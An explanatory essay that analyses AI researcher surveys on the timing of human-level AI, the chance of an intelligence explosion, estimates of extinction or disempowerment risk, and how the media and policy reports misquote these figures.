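In the 2023 ESPAI, the median respondent gave an 80% chance that technology would advance dramatically faster within thirty years of HLMI, but only a 20% chance that it would do so within two. Researchers disagreed about how abruptly progress would speed up. Most thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but more than half gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

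### Three questions about acceleration

In 2023, about a third of respondents received one of three questions about the period after HLMI. Some estimated how likely machine intelligence was to make the rate of global technological improvement "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)". Others estimated how likely machines were to become "vastly better than humans at all professions", which could mean either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. Both groups gave estimates for two and thirty years after HLMI.

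A final group rated how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be "broadly correct". According to the argument, if AI did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

Müller and Bostrom had already asked a similar question about superintelligence, so the table includes their medians.

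| Question | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | ESPAI 2016 | ESPAI 2022 | ESPAI 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic speed-up within 2 years | – | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatic speed-up within 30 years | – | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Vastly better machines within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Vastly better machines within 30 years | 75% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Explosion argument broadly correct | – | About even | About even | About even |

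The ESPAI medians have hardly moved. The systems released in 2023 led researchers to expect HLMI sooner, but not to expect its consequences to follow any faster. The medians could still hide a modest shift, because each question received fewer than 300 answers in 2023 and most people chose round numbers.

Answers varied widely around the "about even" median. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, 29% of respondents thought the explosion argument was likely or quite likely to be correct, 24% gave it an about even chance, and 47% thought it was unlikely or quite unlikely to be correct. In the 2016 results from Grace and colleagues, the shares were 29%, 21% and 50%.

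Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. "Most professions" is an easier standard than the ESPAI's "all professions", but their version of HLMI was also less capable, so machines had further to go to meet the standard. Their 75% figure also depends on who answered. The median was 90% among people from the AGI conferences and 50%, the same as in the 2016 ESPAI, among the most-cited authors.

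For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies in August and September 2025. The interviewees largely agreed that AI agents would turn from assistants into autonomous AI developers, but they disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The group was small and hand-picked, so the interviews can't establish how common these views are.

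### Do the answers fit together?

The two-year and thirty-year answers imply that a speed-up is likeliest soon after HLMI. A 20% chance over two years is about 11% a year. At that rate, the chance within thirty years would be

1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 96%.

The median answer was 80%, which implies about 5% a year after the first two years. This pattern is reasonable for someone who doesn't know whether HLMI will set off a rapid feedback loop, because if two years pass without one, progress will probably be slower.

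The 80% chance of a speed-up is harder to reconcile with the 60% chance of vastly better machines. Someone who held both median views would have to see at least a 20% chance that technology advances about ten times faster while machines are still not vastly better than people at every profession. Millions of copies of a machine scientist, each only slightly better than a human one, could make this happen. But those copies would probably be vastly cheaper than human scientists, which counts as vastly better under the question's wording. Some respondents may have overlooked the clause about cost, or doubted that machines would pull far ahead in *every* profession.

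The median respondent thought the explosion argument had about an even chance of being correct, while the annual rates above give roughly a 30% chance of a dramatic speed-up within five years of HLMI. These figures are compatible because the argument is only that a feedback loop *could* make progress that fast. A researcher can accept the argument and still expect slow experiments or a shortage of computer chips to prevent the speed-up. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but considered one a substantial possibility.

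### Do they fit the arrival dates?

The 2023 forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. If the chance of vastly better machines within thirty years is 60% whenever HLMI arrives, the chance that they exist by 2077 is at least

0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

The true figure would be a little higher, because HLMI could arrive after 2047 and still lead to such machines by 2077.

The FAOL forecast looks odd beside this result. A straight line between its 10% and 50% dates gives about a 30% chance of FAOL by 2077. Researchers gave machines that are better and cheaper at every occupation about the same chance as machines that are *vastly* better, although the lower standard should be easier to reach. This also suggests that the FAOL date is too late to be consistent with their other answers.

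The period the questions ask about also starts very late. HLMI is "a very high bar", as Mowshowitz remarks, because it covers every task, including physical ones. AI could take over most research years before it can wire a house. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to write a high-quality machine-learning paper by 2042, five years before the HLMI date. Someone who expects progress to speed up in those five years might give a low answer because they see little room for another tenfold increase afterwards. The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence that researchers expect a gradual transition. A question about the years after AI automates AI research would be a better test.

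### HLMI soon, with little acceleration afterwards

Suppose a researcher expects HLMI by 2035 but gives only a 10% chance of a dramatic speed-up in technological progress in the thirty years after it. She expects machines to soon do every part of a scientist's job better and more cheaply than any scientist, yet she expects technology to advance at roughly its old pace. These views are consistent only if something other than a shortage of skilled researchers is holding technology back.

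Waiting time is one candidate. A trial of a drug's effects over five years takes five years, however clever the scientists. Let s be the share of research time that machines can't shorten, and suppose they do everything else k times faster. Research as a whole then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

If s is 20%, research can become at most five times faster, even if machines do all the other work instantly. A tenfold speed-up requires s to be below 10%. Our researcher could reasonably think that s is well above that in medicine, energy or construction. Her view is less plausible for software and mathematics, which involve little waiting. She also has to assume that machines won't find ways around the delays, for example by replacing long trials with accurate simulations.

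She might instead think that machines learn mainly from human work and will improve slowly once they have nothing left to copy. That would be a good reason to doubt that they will become vastly more capable than people, but a weaker reason to doubt a speed-up, because cheap machines that only match the best scientists could still work in enormous numbers.

Expecting a late HLMI followed by an intelligence explosion is just as coherent. Someone might hold this view if they think original research is the last and hardest ability for machines to acquire. Nobody has published a count of how many respondents hold either view. The anonymised 2023 data would make a count possible, since close to 200 people should have both given a date for HLMI and answered the question about a speed-up.

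### Good and bad outcomes

Each respondent also divides 100% probability among five possible long-run impacts of HLMI. The table gives the results for three surveys, including the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues.

| Impact | Median, 2016 | Median, 2019 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% | 25% | 29% |
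| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 2% | 5% | 9% |

The 2023 medians add up to only 75%, because the middle answer for each outcome can come from a different person. For both extreme outcomes, the mean is about twice the median, because a minority of respondents gave those outcomes high probabilities.

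In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

Müller and Bostrom used nearly the same five categories, with "existential catastrophe" as the worst. Respondents across their four groups gave it a mean probability of 18%, but the mean was 24% among people from the AGI conferences and 8% among the most-cited authors. The latter is close to the 9% in the 2023 ESPAI, so the high overall mean probably reflects who attended those conferences.

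Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The predicted date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier over the same period, so researchers evidently did not conclude that an earlier arrival would be more dangerous. Part of the fall may be due to a difference in who answered the question, since 559 of 738 respondents did so in 2022, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023.

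### Four ways to ask about extinction

Respondents also get one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table compares the 2023 answers with those for "extremely bad" outcomes.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run impact, if HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
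| Extinction or similar from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extinction or similar because people can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Grace and colleagues describe the last three shares as "at least" 10% in one place and "greater than" 10% in another. "At least" must be right for the question about control, because if 51% of people had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10%.

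Adding a time limit lowered the mean, as it should, because extinction within a century is only part of the risk of extinction at any time. Extinction from losing control of AI received the highest estimates, which is inconsistent because it is only one part of the risk of extinction from AI advances. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2.3 points between the means for these two risks, and the actual gap was 3.2. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

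The gap between 9% and 16.2% is even stranger, because "extremely bad" should include extinction and much else. The question format may explain it, since people tend to spread probability evenly over the options they are given. This pulls answers towards 20% when there are five options and towards 50% when the only options are that an event happens or doesn't.

These figures cover severe disempowerment as well as extinction, as Grace acknowledges in the AI Impacts FAQ, so none of them is an estimate of extinction alone. Some respondents also mentioned other catastrophes in their comments. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines left out severe disempowerment, which the question also covered.

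### Does "5%" just mean "very small"?

People with little practice with probabilities might type 5% when they mean something like one in a million. The experiment by Karger and colleagues gives this objection some support, because a different answer format produced far lower estimates.

Grace replies that someone who believes the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more. If 5% meant almost nothing, either those higher answers would be mistakes too, or opinions would be oddly split, with many people well above 10% and hardly anyone near 5%. And if careful thought led to tiny estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should give lower figures than the rest, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones.

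The reply is a good answer to the claim that researchers see practically no risk. Forecasts by people who spent months on the question also suggest that the risk is not negligible. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters gave 0.38%, far lower than 5% but thousands of times higher than one in a million.

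The reply doesn't show that 5% is a precise estimate. Researchers may use it as a stock answer for "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", much as they use "ten years" for tasks that seem within reach. That would explain why the median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the mean fell by more than a third from 2022 to 2023. The mean and the share of answers above a threshold are more sensitive to changes in opinion than the median.

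AI Impacts announced the 2024 round under a title describing advanced AI as "unsafe", but the announcement contains no figures for outcomes, extinction or progress after HLMI. The 2023 answers are therefore the latest that can be compared with earlier rounds.

Researchers in the 2023 ESPAI disagreed about whether slower progress would help. When asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Support for slowing down may have grown since 2023, but the surveys can't establish a trend because they put different questions to different people,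 and the ESPAI offered no option to stop.

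## How are the results used, and how much weight do they deserve?

Adamczewski found seven academic articles that quoted a date for human-level AI from the 2023 ESPAI. Six gave only the HLMI forecast of 2047, and one also gave the FAOL forecast of 2116. Someone who was 25 at the time of the survey would be 49 in 2047 and 118 in 2116, so a reader who sees only the HLMI date gets a very different idea of whether machines could take over every job within a working life.

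### How the numbers travel

Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Eleven gave no figures from the survey, and two gave figures on other subjects. Of the remaining seven, six gave only the HLMI date. Seven articles are too few for a precise percentage, and academic papers may not be typical of news reports. Still, if those six had each picked one of the two forecasts at random, the chance of all six picking HLMI would be only 1 in 64. The organisers bear little of the blame for the omission, because AI Impacts put the two forecasts side by side when it announced the results.

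The surveys have attracted attention from the start. Grace writes in AI Impacts' FAQ that the paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Reports on the 2023 survey leave out some details.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, opened its article by reporting a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans "in every possible task" by 2047. It kept the condition that science continues undisrupted but left out the requirement that machines also be cheaper. Grace and colleagues had made the same simplification in their abstract, which is where the phrase comes from. The article's opening also gives 2037 as the 10% date for full automation of labor (FAOL), but the 50% date, 2116, appears much further down.

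Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* gives no date for HLMI or FAOL. Its first sentence puts the chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity" at 5%. The median answer to the question about losing control was 10%, and that question covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction. In a TIME profile of Grace, Pillay (2024) wrote that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research, but only 70% of respondents wanted it to have a higher priority.

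Mistakes also reach policymakers. RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* in April 2026. It gives both dates but says that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The survey had told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. RAND's explanation makes the 69-year gap look like the time needed to put capable machines to work. An official could conclude that workers will have decades of warning after machines can do every task, but the survey did not ask about that. Large language models drafted most of the report. RAND's researchers list conflated concepts among the errors they corrected in the drafts, but this one remained.

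Groups that want more attention for AI risk use the survey too. One is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers and encourages them to work on AI risk. Its article *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by Todd, reports both forecasts and points out how odd the gap between them is. But it defines HLMI as AI doing every task "better or more cheaply" than humans, when the survey requires both. It also gives a 20% chance of FAOL by 2079, although the original method reaches 20% by 2051. The article may have taken its HLMI and FAOL dates from two different ways of combining the answers.

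There can be good reasons to prefer the HLMI date. 80,000 Hours argues that "all tasks" is more relevant to when AI might speed up scientific research. A pension planner might reasonably care more about the date for occupations. Readers need to know that both dates exist to judge the choice between them.

### What the surveys are good evidence for

The surveys are much better evidence of what researchers think than of when human-level AI will arrive. Of the researchers who gave probabilities in 2023, about 15% put the chance of HLMI within ten years at 50% or more, and about 15% put the chance within forty years at 10% or less. Neither view is fringe among respondents, and that is true even if they forecast poorly.

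This does depend on who answered, but the bias would have to be large. If either group made up only 3% of the field, its members must have been nearly six times as likely to respond as everyone else. 80,000 Hours concludes that people can't dismiss the idea of AGI arriving soon as "sci fi", but that expert opinion can't establish that it will. Grace makes a similar point about the danger of AI. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about the danger, and a survey can disprove that even if all its forecasts turn out to be wrong.

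Another strength is breadth, because most of the thousands of researchers in the ESPAI have much less to gain from a particular date than leaders of AI companies do. In early 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, those leaders were predicting AGI within two to five years, but they also had investors to attract. Even so, in October 2026 Todd looked back over 18 months of progress and found that the leaders had been closer to the truth than AI researchers in general. Events the leaders had expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

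The RAND review describes surveys as useful because researchers know technical progress and its obstacles firsthand. It adds that repeating similar questions can show how experts respond to major events. Interviews with different prominent scientists over time could not show this, since a new answer might only reflect a different person or question.

RAND also gives weight to the fact that different forecasting methods have moved in the same direction. The median forecast for AGI on Metaculus went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and the dates from models that project the growth of computing power have also moved earlier. This agreement is weaker evidence than the review suggests, because it treats the methods as independent when they are only partly so. Survey respondents, Metaculus users and the people who build the models all saw the same chatbots appear, and they can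 read each other's forecasts. If they overreacted to the same news, all of the dates would be too early.

### Why knowing AI may not be enough

A researcher can publish good papers by specializing in one type of algorithm, as 80,000 Hours points out. Forecasting HLMI also requires estimating how much investors will spend, how quickly factories can make chips and how soon robots will become cheap. Someone who has spent five years making image generators more efficient may know no more about these things than a well-read economist.

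Researchers also get little chance to learn from their forecasting mistakes. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reviewed psychological research on when experts have good judgement. Experts do best on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and when they can break a problem into parts. Weather forecasters can check a forecast the next day, but a researcher who predicted in 2016 that HLMI would arrive in 2061 may have retired before anyone can check. The RAND review calls the lack of a track record the most important limitation of expert surveys.

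Short-range forecasts can be checked against results. The research group Epoch AI scored forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and found that the median forecast was mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research. Half of those forecasters also expected HLMI by 2030. Their one-year success is little help in judging that belief, because someone who expected HLMI in 2060 could have made the same forecasts.

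Armstrong and Sotala separate progress that comes from steady work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind was proving the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve such a problem. Recent events support them. AI seems to have solved one Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, as Todd reports, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Both came decades before researchers' median date of about 2054 for a problem of that kind. If human-level AI needs similar insights, its date is even harder to predict, because nobody knows what those insights are.

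Respondents also have little time to think. Each one in the HLMI group gives at least 21 numbers: three for HLMI, twelve for four tasks, five for the long-run outcomes and one for extinction. The median completion time is about 16 minutes, which allows at most 46 seconds per number, before counting any other questions. This may help explain why changes in wording can move the dates by decades. But more time would not necessarily bring agreement. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of discussion.

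Armstrong and Sotala see disagreement as a reason to distrust experts. If people with the same training reach opposite conclusions, the training probably isn't what produced them. Grace accepts in the FAQ that individual respondents must be fairly inaccurate on average, since their answers differ so much, but replies that the group could still be right. Whether it is depends on how far their errors cancel out. Suppose each of n forecasts has a typical error of σ years, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. The typical error of the average is then

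σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If 1,714 people's forecasts were each off by 30 years and their errors were unrelated, the average forecast would be off by less than a year. If the correlation between their errors were 0.25, the average would be off by 15 years, and adding more people would hardly reduce that. Researchers read the same papers and use the same systems, so some of their errors are surely shared. A large sample is therefore a good reason to trust the survey as a measure of researchers' opinions, but a much weaker reason to trust the date they predict.

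### The study that found experts no better than anyone else

Armstrong and Sotala analyzed 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, from a database going back to 1950. They reduced each prediction to one date and compared the 62 they classed as expert with the 33 they classed as non-expert. The two groups looked almost the same, with 34% of expert predictions and 39% of non-expert predictions putting AI between 16 and 25 years away. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

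They also tested a popular joke that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death, so they rejected the idea.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column showing who was an expert. It did have a column showing how each person had reached their prediction, where exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority". That label covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts, while experts who used a model or an argument ended up in the other group. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both groups.

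Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, a post with the same title, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding about how the data had been coded. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
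| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The original evidence that AI researchers are no different from other people no longer holds, but the table doesn't show that they are more accurate. The argument about feedback is unaffected because it didn't depend on the spreadsheet.

The pattern of predicting human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead has survived in a weaker form. Armstrong still saw a tendency towards 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", and the RAND review repeats the finding but warns that the dataset is small. The ESPAI gives the pattern little support, since its expected wait for HLMI was 45 years in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, and only the last falls within the supposed range.

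### Should anyone act on the dates?

Grace defends the surveys by pointing out that governments can't avoid guessing about the future. A minister who decides whether to speed up a technology or regulate it is already relying on a guess about how large its benefits and harms will be. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She calls the forecasts rough estimates, and thinks they should lead to more careful analysis of the problems they point to before anyone acts on the exact numbers.

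This claim is modest and hard to dispute, but a published number can also attract more trust than an unstated guess. An official who reads "2047" may think she has 20 years to prepare, when she might have kept her options open if she had known she was guessing. The range of forecasts guards against this better than the median date does.

80,000 Hours treats researchers as one of five groups of experts, each with its own weaknesses. The groups gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by dates ranging from 2026 for company leaders to 2047 for superforecasters who answered in 2022, with published researchers at about 2032. Their definitions of AGI differed, so the dates are only loosely comparable. The article gives some weight to every group and argues against waiting for a consensus, since a passenger would be foolish to wait for one when 30% of experts say the aeroplane will explode.

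The comparison with an airline passenger works well for cheap precautions but less well for costly ones, because a passenger can take another flight, while a government that retrains millions of workers too early can't get the money back. The arrival of human-level AI is also not a disaster in itself, so a forecast of its date is only part of a forecast of harm.

O'Donovan and colleagues would rather ask researchers about their values and concerns than about dates. They cite work in the sociology of technology that predicts that people closest to a technology will be more uncertain about it than people one step removed. They want policymakers and researchers to work on risks that already concern the public, instead of speculating about future ones. Fraudsters already use deepfakes, for example, and nobody needs a forecast to see that. But some decisions have to be made before the harm appears.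 A school system that takes fifteen years to train a doctor has to assume something about what machines will do by then, and it can't get that assumption from a survey of researchers' worries.

The RAND review proposes using forecasts to choose scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and RAND suggests treating AGI the same way. It recommends deciding in advance which events should make governments reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Workforce policy could respond to job losses as they appear, but safety measures would need to start earlier, when AI first gains a dangerous ability.

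This avoids relying on a single date, which suits forecasts as spread out as these, but it still requires probabilities. A government with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on preparing for AGI in 2030 and how much on preparing for it in 2080. Even an equal split would imply a guess about which is more likely, so Grace's argument applies here too.

### Reading one headline

VentureBeat's opening could be shortened to a headline such as "50% chance that AI beats humans at every task by 2047". Its figures are correct, but a reader needs several more facts to understand it.

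The milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which also requires machines to be cheaper than people. The headline omits both this requirement and the 2116 date from respondents who were asked about all occupations.

The wording of the question changed the forecast even for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which was 2040 among people who named years and 2057 among people who gave probabilities. The headline also omits the condition that science continues undisrupted.

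**The method of combining answers** was to average everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski's combined curve for HLMI and FAOL gives 2073 instead.

The range runs from a 20% chance by 2031 to an 80% chance by 2110. Adamczewski suggests a headline with no middle date, saying that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This makes the uncertainty clear, but those years come from the merged answers, so readers can't see how much earlier the HLMI forecast was.

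Respondents took the survey in October 2023, when 2027 was four years away. VentureBeat described 2027 as "just three years" away, counting from the publication of the results in January 2024.

A more accurate sentence would be: "In October 2023, AI researchers gave machines a 20% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2031, and a 50% chance by 2047, but those asked about every job instead gave a 50% chance by 2116." This is too long for a headline but would fit in the first paragraph of an article.

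A reader in December 2026 also has to allow for three years of news. Newer forecasts can't simply replace older ones, because they concern different milestones. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but such a system would not have to do physical work such as wiring houses. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), discusses an annual industry review, the State of AI Report, that predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee compares this with LEAP's median of 2050, which comes with a definition, and asks how anyone could score the report's prediction a year later. However, even Lee's opening summary doesn't mention that LEAP's median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

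Since the 2023 survey, AI has done research mathematics that respondents did not expect until the 2040s or later, so the same researchers would probably now give a date earlier than 2047.
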